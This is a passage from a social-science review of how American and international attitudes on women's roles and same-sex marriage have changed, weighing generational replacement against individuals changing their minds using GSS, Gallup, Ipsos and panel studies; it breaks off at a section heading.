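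Brewster and Padavic (2000) extended the comparison to 1996, again separating turnover from change within cohorts. They noticed that the pace had slowed but thought that liberalisation "has not yet run its course", a forecast that Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman later quoted as typical of the field's optimism. Shu and Meagher (2018), in *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, cite Brewster and Padavic and Mason and Lu for the view that replacement was largely responsible for the rise before the mid-1990s. This overstates the role of replacement in the early years, when Mason and Lu found most of the change within cohorts.

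In 2004 Brooks and Bolzendahl considered a further influence, ideological learning, in which people who come to accept equal rights in general apply them to women too. They linked views of women's roles to a scale of attitudes on civil rights, civil liberties and sexual tolerance. Of the explanations for change within cohorts, this one comes closest to describing people moved by reasons, but a correlation between two sets of attitudes cannot show which changed first.

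*The End of the Gender Revolution?* (Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman 2011) attributes about half of the rise in egalitarian attitudes between 1974 and 1994 to replacement. A rough calculation supports this estimate. The share of adults who rejected the male-breadwinner ideal rose by 29 points from 1977 to 1994, or 1.7 points a year. At a turnover of 2% a year, replacement alone could have produced this rise only if new adults had been 85 points more likely to reject the ideal than the people dying. But even in 1994, only 84% of people aged 18 to 25 rejected it (Fate-Dixon 2017, *Are Some Millennials Rethinking the Gender Revolution?*), so almost everyone who died would have had to support it. Producing half of the rise requires a gap of about 43 points, which is believable.

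Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, nevertheless concluded that cohort succession mainly drove the change while it lasted. He divided respondents into 32 birth groups, compared them across 32 surveys, and found that people born in the same years gave similar answers whenever the GSS interviewed them. His conclusion and the estimate of one half are closer than they look. He covered more than forty years, and losses within cohorts after 1994 partly cancelled the earlier gains. He also measured how much answers vary by birth year and by survey year, which is different from dividing a trend between replacement and change within cohorts. In the earlier invented example, support rose by 0.6 points with each calendar year and by 0.5 with each later year of birth. Respondents born 40 years apart therefore differed by 20 points, while each cohort moved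 by only 12 points over the 20 years of surveys. The differences between cohorts were larger, even though most of the 20-point trend came from change within them.

### The stall of the 1990s

The share rejecting the male-breadwinner ideal fell by about 5 points between 1994 and 2000. Replacement was still raising it, because the people dying in those years were mostly born before 1930 and were much more traditional than the young adults replacing them. If replacement was still adding 0.85 points a year, as Cotter and colleagues estimated it had over the previous twenty years, it added about 5 points in those six years, so the share within cohorts must have fallen by about 10 points to produce the net fall of 5. If replacement had slowed to half that rate, the fall within cohorts would still have been 7 or 8 points.

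The stall was also widespread. In a briefing for the Council on Contemporary Families, Cotter and his co-authors found the same course of progress, stall and restart among men and women, liberals and conservatives, and people with different levels of education. The Silent Generation (born 1925–45), the baby boomers (1946–64) and Generation X (1965–80) followed it too. The cause therefore seems to have affected everybody, and the stall can't be explained by one group turning against women's employment and pulling the average down. However, neither the attacks of September 2001 nor the recession of 2008 came at the right time to explain why progress resumed.

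Researchers have attributed the slowdown to the prosperity of the 1990s, which let more families live on one income; the decline of the organised women's movement; a more conservative culture; and the spread of intensive parenting among families anxious about their children's prospects. Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman favoured a cultural explanation, in which Americans believed in equal opportunity but also believed that men and women are naturally suited to different roles. The Society Pages, a sociology site, carries a similar argument about American youth. Young people with educated or employed mothers were more egalitarian than their peers, and there were more of them every year, but this did not fully explain the trend in young people's attitudes. The researchers reached the cultural explanation largely by elimination, so its strength depends on which alternatives they tested.

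Shu and Meagher tested other explanations using 45,125 respondents from the 20 GSS surveys between 1977 and 2016. They compared changes in opinion with three conditions in the year before each survey: equality in the labour market (women's employment combined with the pay gap between women and men), economic growth, and the share of employed men who usually worked 50 hours a week or more. Equality in the labour market rose together with egalitarian attitudes until the early 1990s, but it kept rising when attitudes turned, so it cannot explain the stall. Economic growth made no statistically significant difference. Men's long hours fitted much better, rising shortly before the downturn in attitudes and declining before the recovery. Shu and Meagher think that when men work very long hours, their partners do more at home and employers come to see mothers as less committed, which makes the old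 division of labour look natural even to people whose own lives have not changed.

With all three measures in the model, Shu and Meagher account for about 92% of the variation between survey years that remains after allowing for age and cohort. This figure is not conclusive, because there are only 20 survey years to explain, and a model with several year-level measures, one of them fitted with a curve, can match 20 points quite easily. The link also weakened after 2010, when men's hours stopped falling and egalitarian answers kept rising. Shu and Meagher say that they cannot establish cause, and that attitudes and working patterns probably influenced each other.

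If this explanation is right, long working hours changed the moral views of a whole population without anyone having to argue for the older view. Part of the earlier rise in egalitarian views may also have happened without argument, because people who take jobs, or whose wives and mothers do, tend to become more egalitarian. Seeing a colleague do her work well can persuade people. But a woman who takes a job because her family needs the money, and afterwards decides that working mothers do no harm, may only be making her opinion fit her circumstances. A decomposition includes both kinds of change in the within-cohort part.

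### Why replacement has less left to do

After 2000 opinion within cohorts recovered, but by 2012 the older generations had only returned to their mid-1990s peaks. Cotter and his co-authors concluded that the average passed its old record mainly because of the arrival of the millennials, born after 1980. With four more years of data, Cotter found little trend within individual generations after the stall, and found that the average was rising because millennials were replacing people born before the late 1920s.

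Generational replacement is becoming a weaker source of change. In 1977 the gap between the oldest of these generations and the baby boomers was nearly as large as the entire rise from 1977 to 2016. The differences among boomers, Generation X and millennials are barely as large as the rise from 2012 to 2016 alone. Once the people born in the 1920s and 1930s are gone, the people dying will be boomers, whose views are much like those of the people replacing them.

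A short calculation shows how much this matters. Fate-Dixon reports that 68% of all adults rejected the male-breadwinner ideal in 2014. For people aged 18 to 25 she gives about 75%, but her separate figures of 55% for the men and 72% for the women imply a combined share nearer 64%. Take the higher figure first, and suppose that new adults keep arriving at 75% while the people dying hold the views of the average adult of 2014:

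yearly change = 2% × (75 − 68) = 0.14 points

That is 1.4 points in a decade, about a sixth of what replacement added per decade before 1994. With support among new adults at 64%, replacement would lower overall support by 0.08 points a year. If support were 75% among both new adults and the people dying, replacement would add nothing, even though just as many people would die and come of age each year.

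Shu and Meagher suggest that replacement may even reverse the trend. In their data, Generation X and the millennials answer much as the boomers do, despite being younger. Shu and Meagher argue that, since people tend to become more traditional with age, the younger generations will be less egalitarian than the boomers by the time they are old. In their model, egalitarianism peaks among cohorts born in the 1950s and declines somewhat with each later cohort.

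The argument depends on the effect of ageing, which the survey cannot measure separately. If people born since the 1950s give much the same answers in any one year, and ageing makes people more traditional, then later cohorts must indeed be more traditional once age is accounted for. If ageing has no effect, the same answers mean only that attitudes have stopped changing from one cohort to the next. Shu and Meagher show in their own graphs that generations change little as they age, but point out that a general rise in egalitarian opinion could have hidden a shift towards traditional views with age.

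Researchers disagree about whether the youngest generation in these data is more egalitarian than the boomers. WRAL's *Americans Value Equality at Work More Than Equality at Home* describes an analysis of 27,000 GSS respondents up to 2016 by the sociologist William Scarborough, who found the millennials more egalitarian than any earlier generation, with little difference between the boomers and the generation after them. Cotter also finds the millennials slightly more egalitarian. The disagreement is over a small gap and probably comes from different choices of scale and statistical controls. Nobody finds a gap among these generations as large as the one that drove change in the 1970s and 1980s.

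### Young men and young women

The first sign that young men might be returning to traditional views came from the 2014 GSS. Fate-Dixon found that the share of men aged 18 to 25 who rejected the male-breadwinner ideal had fallen from 83% in 1994 to 55% in 2014, when 67% of older men rejected it. Among young women the share had fallen from 85% to 72%. She cautioned that the GSS interviews only about 200 people of that age in a year. With roughly 100 men, the margin of error on the 55% is about 10 points either way, so the fall was probably real, but its size was very uncertain. In 2016 the gap between men and women of all ages was the smallest in the series, because men's views had moved closer to women's.

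The American Institute for Boys and Men has since drawn smoothed trends for men and women under and over 30, and reports steadily rising support for equality in all four groups. It also found that young women have become more likely to want employers to make special efforts to hire and promote women, while young men have become less likely to want this. Someone can oppose preferential treatment because they believe in equal treatment, just as white Americans' opposition to preferential hiring need not express racial prejudice.

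The most alarming figures come from an online survey of 23,268 adults in 29 countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran between 24 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) reports the answers on marriage. Generation Z here means people born from the mid-1990s to 2012.

| Agrees that... | Gen Z men | Boomer men | Gen Z women | Boomer women |
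|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wife should always obey her husband | 31% | 13% | 18% | 6% |
| a woman should not appear too independent or self-sufficient | 24% | 12% | 15% | 9% |
| men are expected to do too much to support equality | 59% | 45% | 41% | 30% |

Young women also give the traditional answer more often than older women on all three statements, which headlines about young men tend to omit. Yet 54% of Gen Z women call themselves feminists, against about 40% of boomer women, according to Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026). Gen Z men are also more likely than boomer men to call themselves feminists, by 36% to 27%, and are the group most likely to think that a successful career makes a woman more attractive to men.

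Part of this odd combination could come from the question format. These items all ask people to agree or disagree, so if younger respondents are readier to agree with any statement, they will look both more feminist and more patriarchal than their elders. That cannot be the whole explanation, because about the same share of men in every generation, just over half, agree that things would work better with more women in positions of responsibility.

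The mix of countries matters more. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that the result is sensitive to how the countries are combined, because answers on obedience vary enormously between them. If a larger share of the young respondents than of the old ones came from countries where most people hold traditional views, pooling them would produce a gap between generations even if there were none within any country. The average of 29 countries is also a poor guide to any one of them. In a 2026 US poll described in The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think*, younger men were more progressive than Generation X or boomer men on every question about changing gender norms.

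Ipsos also has trend data, which are more informative than comparing age groups in a single year. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of people who think that equal rights for women have gone far enough in their country rose in nearly all of the 24 countries surveyed in both years, including from 28% to 46% in Poland. At a turnover of 2% a year, about 14% of adults are new after seven years, so replacement could not have produced an 18-point rise even if every newcomer agreed and everyone who died had disagreed. Most of the Polish change probably came from people who were already adults. They have not necessarily become less egalitarian, because someone with the same ideals may reasonably say that things have gone far enough once the law or the workplace has improved.

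For the United States, the evidence still suggests that younger people are at least as egalitarian as their elders, but their lead on the GSS questions is small and rests on few interviews for the youngest men. Across the 29 countries, young men are probably more traditional than old men about authority within marriage, but it is much less certain how large the difference is and whether it holds within most of the individual countries. The gap between young men and young women is better established because it appears on nearly every question in the Ipsos survey, though older men and women differ as well.

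### Replacement has no direction of its own

For most of the twentieth century, replacement made American attitudes more egalitarian because each new cohort was more egalitarian than the last. It has the opposite effect when the people entering the population are less egalitarian than the people leaving it. If Gen Z men in the 29 countries took the place of boomer men and both groups kept their present views on obedience, then by the replacement formula the share of men who think a wife should always obey her husband would rise by 2% × (31 − 13), or 0.36 points a year. After 25 years it would be 9 points higher.

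That projection assumes that the young men's opinions will last. After a few years of marriage, some of them may stop believing that a wife should obey her husband. If so, the gap is due to age, and generational replacement will pass on little of it. The hopeful forecasts of the 1990s relied on the same assumption, that egalitarian young people would remain egalitarian, but their cohorts became less egalitarian over the following six years.

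The effect of generational replacement depends on what people experience before and just after they reach adulthood. In Shu and Meagher's analysis, schooling, family arrangements, religion and women's employment accounted for 58% of the differences in attitude between American cohorts, and adding political and moral outlook raised the figure to 77.5%. The second figure slightly overstates the strength of the explanation, since views on sexual tolerance are close to the attitudes being explained. Later cohorts seem to have been more egalitarian largely because more of them had been to college and lived in families where women worked. As these conditions changed more slowly, the differences between cohorts shrank.

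Young people also learn what others expect of them, and they can get this wrong. In the Ipsos survey, 21% of respondents agreed that a husband should have the final word on important decisions at home, but 31% thought people in their country believed it. Heejung Chung, director of the King's College London institute that helped run the survey, says the gap between personal views and perceived expectations is especially wide among Gen Z men. If some of these men are adopting a rule because they think most people accept it, replacement could make the rule more common even though most of their elders reject it. Telling them what their elders actually think might change some minds, though not if they had reached the view for themselves.

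## Support for same-sex marriage since 1988

In 1988 the GSS first asked Americans whether homosexual couples should have the right to marry, and 11.6% agreed. By 2016 the share was 59.2% (Rosenfeld 2017, *Moving a Mountain*). Support rose by an average of 1.7 points a year, a little faster than white support for integrated schools rose between 1942 and 1984. Researchers also know more about why adults changed their minds on same-sex marriage, because some researchers questioned the same people several times while opinion was changing. Support has been falling since about 2022.

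### How much of the rise came from replacement

Opposition to same-sex marriage in the GSS fell from 71% in 1988 to 52% in 2006. In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes toward Gay Marriage* (2011), the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about two thirds of the fall (13 points) to change within cohorts and one third (6 points) to replacement. Replacement therefore lowered opposition by about 0.35 points a year. If 2% of the population turns over each year, this requires the people dying to be about 18 points more opposed than the people coming of age, which is an ordinary gap between old and young.

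Support then rose faster, from 39% in 2008 to 59.2% in 2016, or 2.5 points a year. Replacement alone could produce at most 2 points a year. At the pace Baunach found, replacement would have accounted for only about 3 of the 20 points.

Kranjac and Wagmiller studied answers to the GSS question on same-sex relations over a longer period. The first row of the table repeats their result for 1973–1991, when replacement and change within cohorts almost cancelled each other out. The other rows cover the later periods and the full span. The figures are in percentage points, and again the two parts do not add up exactly to the total.

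| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Replacement added about 0.3 points a year in the first period and 0.5 in the last. Change within cohorts rose from −0.3 points a year to +1.3, so it produced most of the acceleration. Kranjac and Wagmiller also ran a logistic model, in which a move from 10% to 15% counts as larger than a move from 50% to 55%. In that model, replacement contributed almost the same amount per year in all three periods.

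They then controlled for changes in the population's race, region, family structure, education, political views and churchgoing. This hardly altered the within-cohort part, but it cut the replacement part by 46% over the whole period and by 60–70% within each shorter period. Much of the replacement effect, then, came from newer cohorts differing from older ones in these characteristics. Political views are an awkward control, though, because a person's views on gay rights may be part of the reason they call themselves liberal.

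Within cohorts, acceptance of same-sex relations fell by 0.3 points a year before 1991 and rose by 1.3 points a year afterwards. If ageing had the same effect throughout, it cannot explain this reversal, and the difference must come from something that changed in the country.

Rosenfeld's comparison of generations also suggests that many people changed their minds. Until about 1990, the GI generation, the Silent Generation and the baby boomers all grew more hostile to gay sex each year. Around 1992, the Silent Generation, the boomers and Generation X all began to grow less hostile, at average ages of about 60, 40 and 20. The share of all adults who called gay sex "always wrong" dropped from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Generational replacement could account for at most 4 of those 11 points.

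In *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US*, Twenge and Blake (2020) tried to separate the effects of age, period and cohort on support for same-sex marriage, using answers from 13,483 adults surveyed in 1988 and between 2004 and 2018. They concluded that the rise was "primarily due to time period". Separating the three effects requires an assumption that the survey data cannot test, but the conclusion is plausible because people aged 20, 40 and 60 changed direction together. Keleher and Smith analysed GSS answers on same-sex relations up to 2004 and found that replacement and period both had substantial effects.

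Attitudes to premarital sex changed more through generational replacement. In *Sexual morality*, Downey finds that the share of Americans who think it always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. More than 70% of people born in 1900 gave one of those answers, compared with close to 10% of people born in the 2000s, while the period effect varied by only about 8 points. Among the four questions on sexual morality that Downey compares, same-sex relations have by far the largest period effect. Americans therefore became more liberal on both questions in the same decades, mostly through replacement on premarital sex and largely through changes among adults on same-sex relations.

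### How unusual the speed was

Rosenfeld compared attitudes toward same-sex marriage with every other attitude that two long-running surveys had measured at least three times over at least ten years. That gave him 483 questions from the GSS and 187 from the American National Election Studies. For each question, he calculated the difference between the first and last measurements and the average change per year.

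Support for same-sex marriage rose by more than 47 points in total, the largest rise in the GSS, and by 1.76 points a year on a fitted line. The median GSS question changed by 5.4 points in total and 0.24 points a year, and 95% of questions changed by less than 0.97 points a year. Opinion on abortion is more typical. The share of Americans who thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion fell from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016.

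Rosenfeld acknowledges that the ranking depends somewhat on how he counted answers. The same-sex marriage question has a neutral middle answer, which he grouped with disapproval. If he had dropped neutral answers, several questions about interracial marriage would have shown a larger total change. Support for legal marijuana rose about as fast as support for same-sex marriage if both are measured from 1988. Some attitudes on civil rights changed faster in the 1960s, though over fewer years and by less in total. His method also understates changes that later reversed. None of this contradicts his main claim, which is only that support for same-sex marriage belongs to a small group of attitudes that changed both greatly and quickly.

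Specialists did not expect the rise in support for same-sex marriage. In 2008 only Massachusetts and Connecticut allowed same-sex couples to marry, and supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. Several scholars thought success was so far off that pressing for marriage would do more harm than good.

### Following the same people from 2008 to 2016

Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,378 American adults in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016 to find out why individuals changed their minds. Each time, respondents chose between no legal recognition for gay couples, civil unions or domestic partnerships only, and full marriage rights. Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points. Replacement contributed nothing to this rise, since the survey followed the same people. They answered on a computer or a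 television set, which puts less pressure on them to please an interviewer.

Lee and Mutz tested three explanations for the growth in support. The first was contact, since more heterosexuals learned that a friend or relative was gay as more gay people came out. The second was that Americans were becoming less religious, and religious Americans are more opposed to same-sex marriage. The third was rising education, which seems to make people more tolerant regardless of how educated others are. By contrast, better-educated people vote more, but participation has not risen as the population has become better educated, probably because it depends on having more schooling than others.

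Lee and Mutz compared each person with the same person at an earlier date. Comparing educated, secular people who have gay friends with other people would be weak evidence, because the groups may differ in many other ways. Following the same people removes the effect of anything constant about them, such as race, upbringing or temperament. Lee and Mutz also included a term for each wave of the survey, to account for any change in opinion common to everyone. In effect, they tested whether people who gained a gay friend between two waves changed their views more than people who did not.

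All three explanations passed this test. The table shows how the predicted chance of supporting full marriage rights changed with a person's circumstances, and how many people in the panel had such a change in circumstances.

| Change in a person's circumstances | Predicted support for full marriage rights | Panel members affected |
|---|---|---|
| From no known gay friend or relative to at least one | Up by more than 20 points | 17% |
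| From attending religious services more than once a week to never | From 18.9% to 53.3% | 28% attended less often, mostly by much less than this |
| From less than a high school education to a bachelor's degree | From 21.8% to 46.3% | About 10% gained some education |

People who stopped calling themselves born-again Christians also became more than twice as likely to support marriage rights. Giving up religious affiliation altogether had no significant effect once the model included churchgoing and born-again identity.

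Lee and Mutz estimated that these changes together explain about 4 of the 13 points, or roughly 30% of the rise, with contact contributing the most. A rough check on contact gives a similar answer. The share of the panel with a friend or relative they knew to be gay rose from 64.0% to 71.3%, and if 7% of people move by 20 points, the average rises by only about 1.5 points. Since 17% had gained such a contact but the share rose by only 7 points, about 10% apparently stopped reporting one. Some friendships end, but the yes-or-no question was probably a noisy measure, so Lee and Mutz may have underestimated the effect of contact.

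Most of the rise therefore remains unexplained. Age, sex, race, income, region and college education did not predict whose support rose more. Support rose more among Republicans than Democrats, and more among moderates than liberals, partly because Democrats and liberals already supported same-sex marriage at high rates. A general shift to the left cannot explain the rise, because the panel as a whole became slightly more conservative and more Republican during these years.

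Comparing people with themselves cannot fully separate changes that happen together. Someone who goes to university may make gay friends, stop attending church and become more tolerant all at once. Causation could also run the other way, since people who come to accept gay marriage may then hear more from gay friends or leave a church whose doctrine they dislike. Lee and Mutz checked for this with a second model that allowed opinions to affect contact and religion, and they still found that contact and religion affected opinions.

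### Coming out, television, courts and politicians

Evidence for contact also comes from the decades before the panel. In Newsweek polls that Rosenfeld used, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. AIDS helped to cause the rise, because it forced gay men to organise politically and so to come out. People with gay friends were more likely to support same-sex marriage, even after Rosenfeld allowed for generation, party, region and other influences. For someone with a 35% chance of supporting it, having a gay friend raised the predicted chance to 53%.

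If that whole difference were causal, a 44-point rise in the share of people with gay friends would add about 8 points to support, which rose by 27 points in the GSS between 1988 and 2008. By this rough calculation, contact would account for about the same modest share of the rise as all the factors in Lee and Mutz's panel combined. But the calculation omits indirect effects. For example, a man whose sister comes out may change how he talks about gay people at work, and his colleagues may then change their minds without knowing any gay people themselves.

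Rosenfeld's other evidence for contact is weaker. He notes that the share of people with gay friends passed 50% around 1995 and support for marriage passed 50% around 2012, and suggests that contact changed opinion slowly. But two rising trends can be made to match by shifting one in time. Gay people are also more likely to come out to people they expect to be supportive, and Rosenfeld's controls can only partly account for this. The panel is better evidence because it compares each person's earlier and later opinions.

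Kranjac and Wagmiller list television and celebrities among the possible causes, including gay characters in popular series and Ellen DeGeneres coming out in 1997. The evidence for this is mostly correlation, and the timing fits only partly, because attitudes had turned five years before DeGeneres came out. Kranjac and Wagmiller also cite experiments by Raj Ghoshal (2009) that support a related idea, that it matters how people describe the issue. In these experiments, appeals that challenged the idea of gay marriage as an inherently religious question made people more accepting of it. This is evidence that arguments can persuade people, but it does not show how much of the national trend came from such arguments, since people in an experiment hear one argument at a time while people outside it hear both sides.

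Court rulings are a less likely cause than they seem, at least for the start of the change, because opinion had turned about twelve years before Massachusetts became the first state to marry same-sex couples in 2004. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018, and *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, came in 2015. But that rise of 2.3 points a year was only slightly faster than before, as acceptance had already been rising by an average of 1.9 points a year since 2004, so the ruling can explain at most a small part of it.

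Studies of the states have reached different conclusions about how legalisation affected opinion. Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay (2015) found that people in states that legalised same-sex unions were much more likely to become more liberal than more conservative afterwards. A 2018 study that Kranjac and Wagmiller cite found a backlash, in which anti-gay feeling rose after the nationwide ruling among some residents of states that had not passed their own laws. Lee and Mutz found no extra shift among panel members whose states had recently legalised same-sex marriage, but their test would miss a law that changed opinion across the whole country at once.

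Politicians may also have started the change. Rosenfeld favours Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign as the cause. Clinton promised to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces, and in his nationally televised speech accepting the nomination he included gay people among the groups wrongly treated as "them". Until then almost all leading politicians had been hostile to gay people, and most heterosexual Americans knew of no gay person whose life might contradict what those politicians said. Clinton later signed two laws that gay activists regarded as betrayals, one of which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The GSS did not ask about same-sex relations in 1992, so its data show only that the turn came between the 1991 and 1993 interviews. Rosenfeld concedes that the timing suggests a link but does not prove one.

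Later leaders had less visible influence. Lee and Mutz found no sign that Barack Obama's support for same-sex marriage moved Democrats or black Americans more than others, or that Pope Francis's milder tone moved Catholics more. Campaign money is also an unlikely explanation, because opponents had far more of it. Rosenfeld shows that Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group, averaged more than $150 million a year from 1990 to 2010, while the five largest national gay rights groups together did not reach $50 million until 2008.

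Of all these causes, contact has the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Experiments on door-to-door conversation test persuasion more directly, because researchers can randomly choose who has the conversation. Rosenfeld describes a case in which contact seems to have changed votes as well as opinions. After a 2003 court decision ordered Massachusetts to allow same-sex marriage, opponents spent several years trying to overturn the decision by amending the state constitution. Supporters arranged for legislators to meet married same-sex couples from their own districts, and some of the legislators had never before talked to an openly gay person. The amendment failed. This case cannot show that the meetings decided the outcome, because public opinion was also shifting quickly.

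### Whether the generations meant the same thing

In *The Gay Marriage Generation* (2018), which draws on interviews with college students and their parents, the sociologist Peter Hart-Brinson argues that the meaning of homosexuality changed between generations, so the rise in support was not simply growing tolerance. Older Americans grew up when people generally thought of homosexuality as deviant behaviour, while younger Americans grew up thinking of it as an identity. Same-sex marriage sounds like a reward for misconduct to someone who holds the older view, whereas refusing it sounds like discrimination to someone who holds the newer one.

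This resembles Mannheim's claim about the lasting force of early impressions. It would also mean that two generations understand the same survey question somewhat differently. Rosenfeld's figures show that support for same-sex marriage is closely tied to moral judgement of gay sex. In 2006, 13% of people who called gay sex "always wrong" supported same-sex marriage, compared with 41% of those who called it "almost always wrong" and 84% of those who called it "not wrong at all".

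Kranjac and Wagmiller's results give some support for a widening difference between generations. Before 1991, people born 40 years apart differed by about 11 points in acceptance when interviewed in the same year. After 2002, they differed by about 22 points. Part of the difference could come from age rather than birth year, but the pattern is what we would expect from Hart-Brinson's argument.

The argument explains change among older people less well. Most of the rise in support came from adults already in the population, including people who had grown up with the old idea. Either they took up the new meaning in middle age, which would make early impressions less binding than the argument suggests, or they accepted gay marriage without changing how they think of homosexuality. Interviews with students and their parents can show how people reason, but not how common each way of thinking was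 or when it spread. Rosenfeld cites Hart-Brinson's work as evidence that knowing a gay person does not always make someone more liberal. This makes sense if meaning matters, because someone who thinks of homosexuality as misbehaviour may see a gay cousin as a relative who has gone wrong.

### The fall since 2022

Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples. Support rose from 27% that year to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026). The share of adults who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62%.

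Most of the change in support is among Republicans. The table shows the percentage of each party that supports legal recognition, using figures from Lotz's *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) and The Christian Post's *Republicans' support for same-sex marriage drops ahead of 10th anniversary of Obergefell* (2025).

| Group | 2004 | Highest level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
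| All adults | About 40 | 71 (2022 and 2023) | 68 | 65 |
| Democrats | 54 | 88 (2025) | 88 | 87 |
| Independents | 48 | 77 (2023) | 76 | 67 |
| Republicans | 22 | 55 (2021 and 2022) | 41 | 37 |

The gap between the parties is now 50 points. In 1988, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans opposed same-sex marriage, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*. The 9-point fall among independents in one year may be partly noise, because a poll of about 1,000 adults includes only a few hundred of them. The Los Angeles Times describes independents' views as largely stable. But the Public Religion Research Institute's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) shows a similar decline on a different question. Support for laws that protect gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination fell from 80% in 2022 to 68% overall, from 82% to 69%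 among independents, and from 66% to 52% among Republicans, but hardly changed among Democrats.

The GSS shows a milder change than Gallup. In the latest GSS data available when ABC News reported in 2025, 63% supported same-sex marriage, slightly more than in 2016. Downey finds that opposition to same-sex relations has risen a little since 2020, after falling by almost 50 points in thirty years. He attributes the increase to a period effect, because each new cohort is still less opposed than the last. The GSS's move to online interviews may explain some of the increase, but it doesn't explain the decline in support in Gallup's polls, because Gallup still used telephone interviews in 2026.

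Replacement did not cause the decline and probably slowed it. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 79% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, against 60% of those aged 55 and over. If people coming of age and people dying have the same levels of support as these two groups, replacement adds about 0.4 points a year. On that assumption, support among existing adults must have fallen by about 7 points between 2023 and 2026 to produce the net fall of 6. Supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the Republican Party could explain some of the fall among Republicans, but not the national fall.

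Party cues are the most obvious explanation for the Republican fall. Semafor's *Support for same-sex marriage plateaus in US* (2024) notes that it followed a midterm campaign with an intense conservative backlash against LGBTQ material in classrooms and the media. Perrotta's *Pride Losing Its Stride?* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, quotes Gallup's remark that the change came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Both observations concern timing, as did Rosenfeld's evidence for Clinton, and neither proves that cues caused the fall. Still, a fall concentrated in the party whose leaders changed their message is easier to explain by cues than by anything Lee and Mutz measured. It is unlikely that enough Republicans lost gay friends, or began attending church more often, to lower their party's support by 18 points in four years.

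The earlier change has lasted better among Democrats than among Republicans. Gallup's national figure rose by 44 points and has since fallen by 6. Support among Democrats has barely fallen, while Republicans gained 33 points between 2004 and 2022 and have since lost more than half of that. Some Republicans may have accepted same-sex marriage only while the people around them did, and others may always have disapproved but kept quiet while disapproval was unpopular. In either case, the answers Republicans gave in 2021 and 2022 overstated how firmly they had changed their minds. Polls taken while the country seemed to be moving steadily toward consensus could not distinguish people who had firmly changed their minds from those who were going along with others.

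In 2024 Gallup predicted that support would rise again at some point in the coming decades if younger adults and the generations after them remained more supportive than their elders. At 0.4 points a year, replacement alone would take about 15 years to bring support back from 65% to 71%, provided that adults stopped turning against same-sex marriage. Between 1973 and 1991, declining acceptance of same-sex relations within cohorts offset nearly all the gains from replacement.

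## What hundreds of survey questions show about adults changing their minds

The Republican retreat on same-sex marriage shows how hard it is to tell, while support is rising, whether people have changed their minds for good. Interviewing the same people twice is not enough, because someone whose answer changes between two interviews may change it back by a third. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey therefore used panels in which the GSS interviewed the same adults three times. They applied the same test to 183 questions, on subjects from abortion and race to churchgoing and visits to bars.

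### Two models and three answers

The test compares the active updating and settled dispositions models of how culture changes. Kiley and Vaisey wrote each model as an equation for a person who answers the same question each year for several years. In the active updating model,

this answer = last answer + new influence

In the settled dispositions model,

this answer = personal baseline + passing influence

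Suppose a man rates his approval of working mothers on a scale from 0 to 10, and his rating rises from 2 to 6 after his wife takes a job. If he is an active updater, his next answer starts from 6, so the effect of her job carries forward. If his disposition is settled, he starts from the same baseline every time, so a sympathetic news story may raise his answer in one interview, but the effect is gone by the next.

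Kiley and Vaisey count any move to a new baseline as active updating, whatever its cause, so evidence of updating does not by itself show that people were persuaded. The settled disposition model also fits people without firm convictions, such as someone who has never thought about a question and answers almost at random, but around the same average each time.

The third answer tells the models apart. The table uses three invented respondents and assumes that no new influence affects the third interview.

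| Respondent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer expected under active updating | Third answer expected under settled dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Clara | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under active updating, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, so the best forecast of the third answer is the second. Under settled dispositions, the first two answers are equally good evidence of a person's baseline, so the best forecast of the third is their average. Clara's answers fit both models, so the test depends on people like Anna and Ben, whose answers changed.

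The same logic applies to yes-or-no questions. If 100 people say no in the first interview and yes in the second, then under active updating nearly all of them will say yes again in the third. Under settled dispositions only about 50 will, because each person has given one untypical answer, which is equally likely to have been the first or the second.

Since a real population may contain both kinds of people, Kiley and Vaisey estimated a blend:

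third answer = *a* + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The number φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as the settled dispositions model implies, and rises toward 1 as lasting change becomes more common. β (beta) measures how consistent people are, and would be 0 if everyone answered at random. The constant *a* shifts the forecasts up or down together. With *a* = 0, β = 1 and φ = 0.62, the forecast for Anna's third answer is about 4.5, much closer to her average than to her latest answer.

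### Few lasting changes in four years

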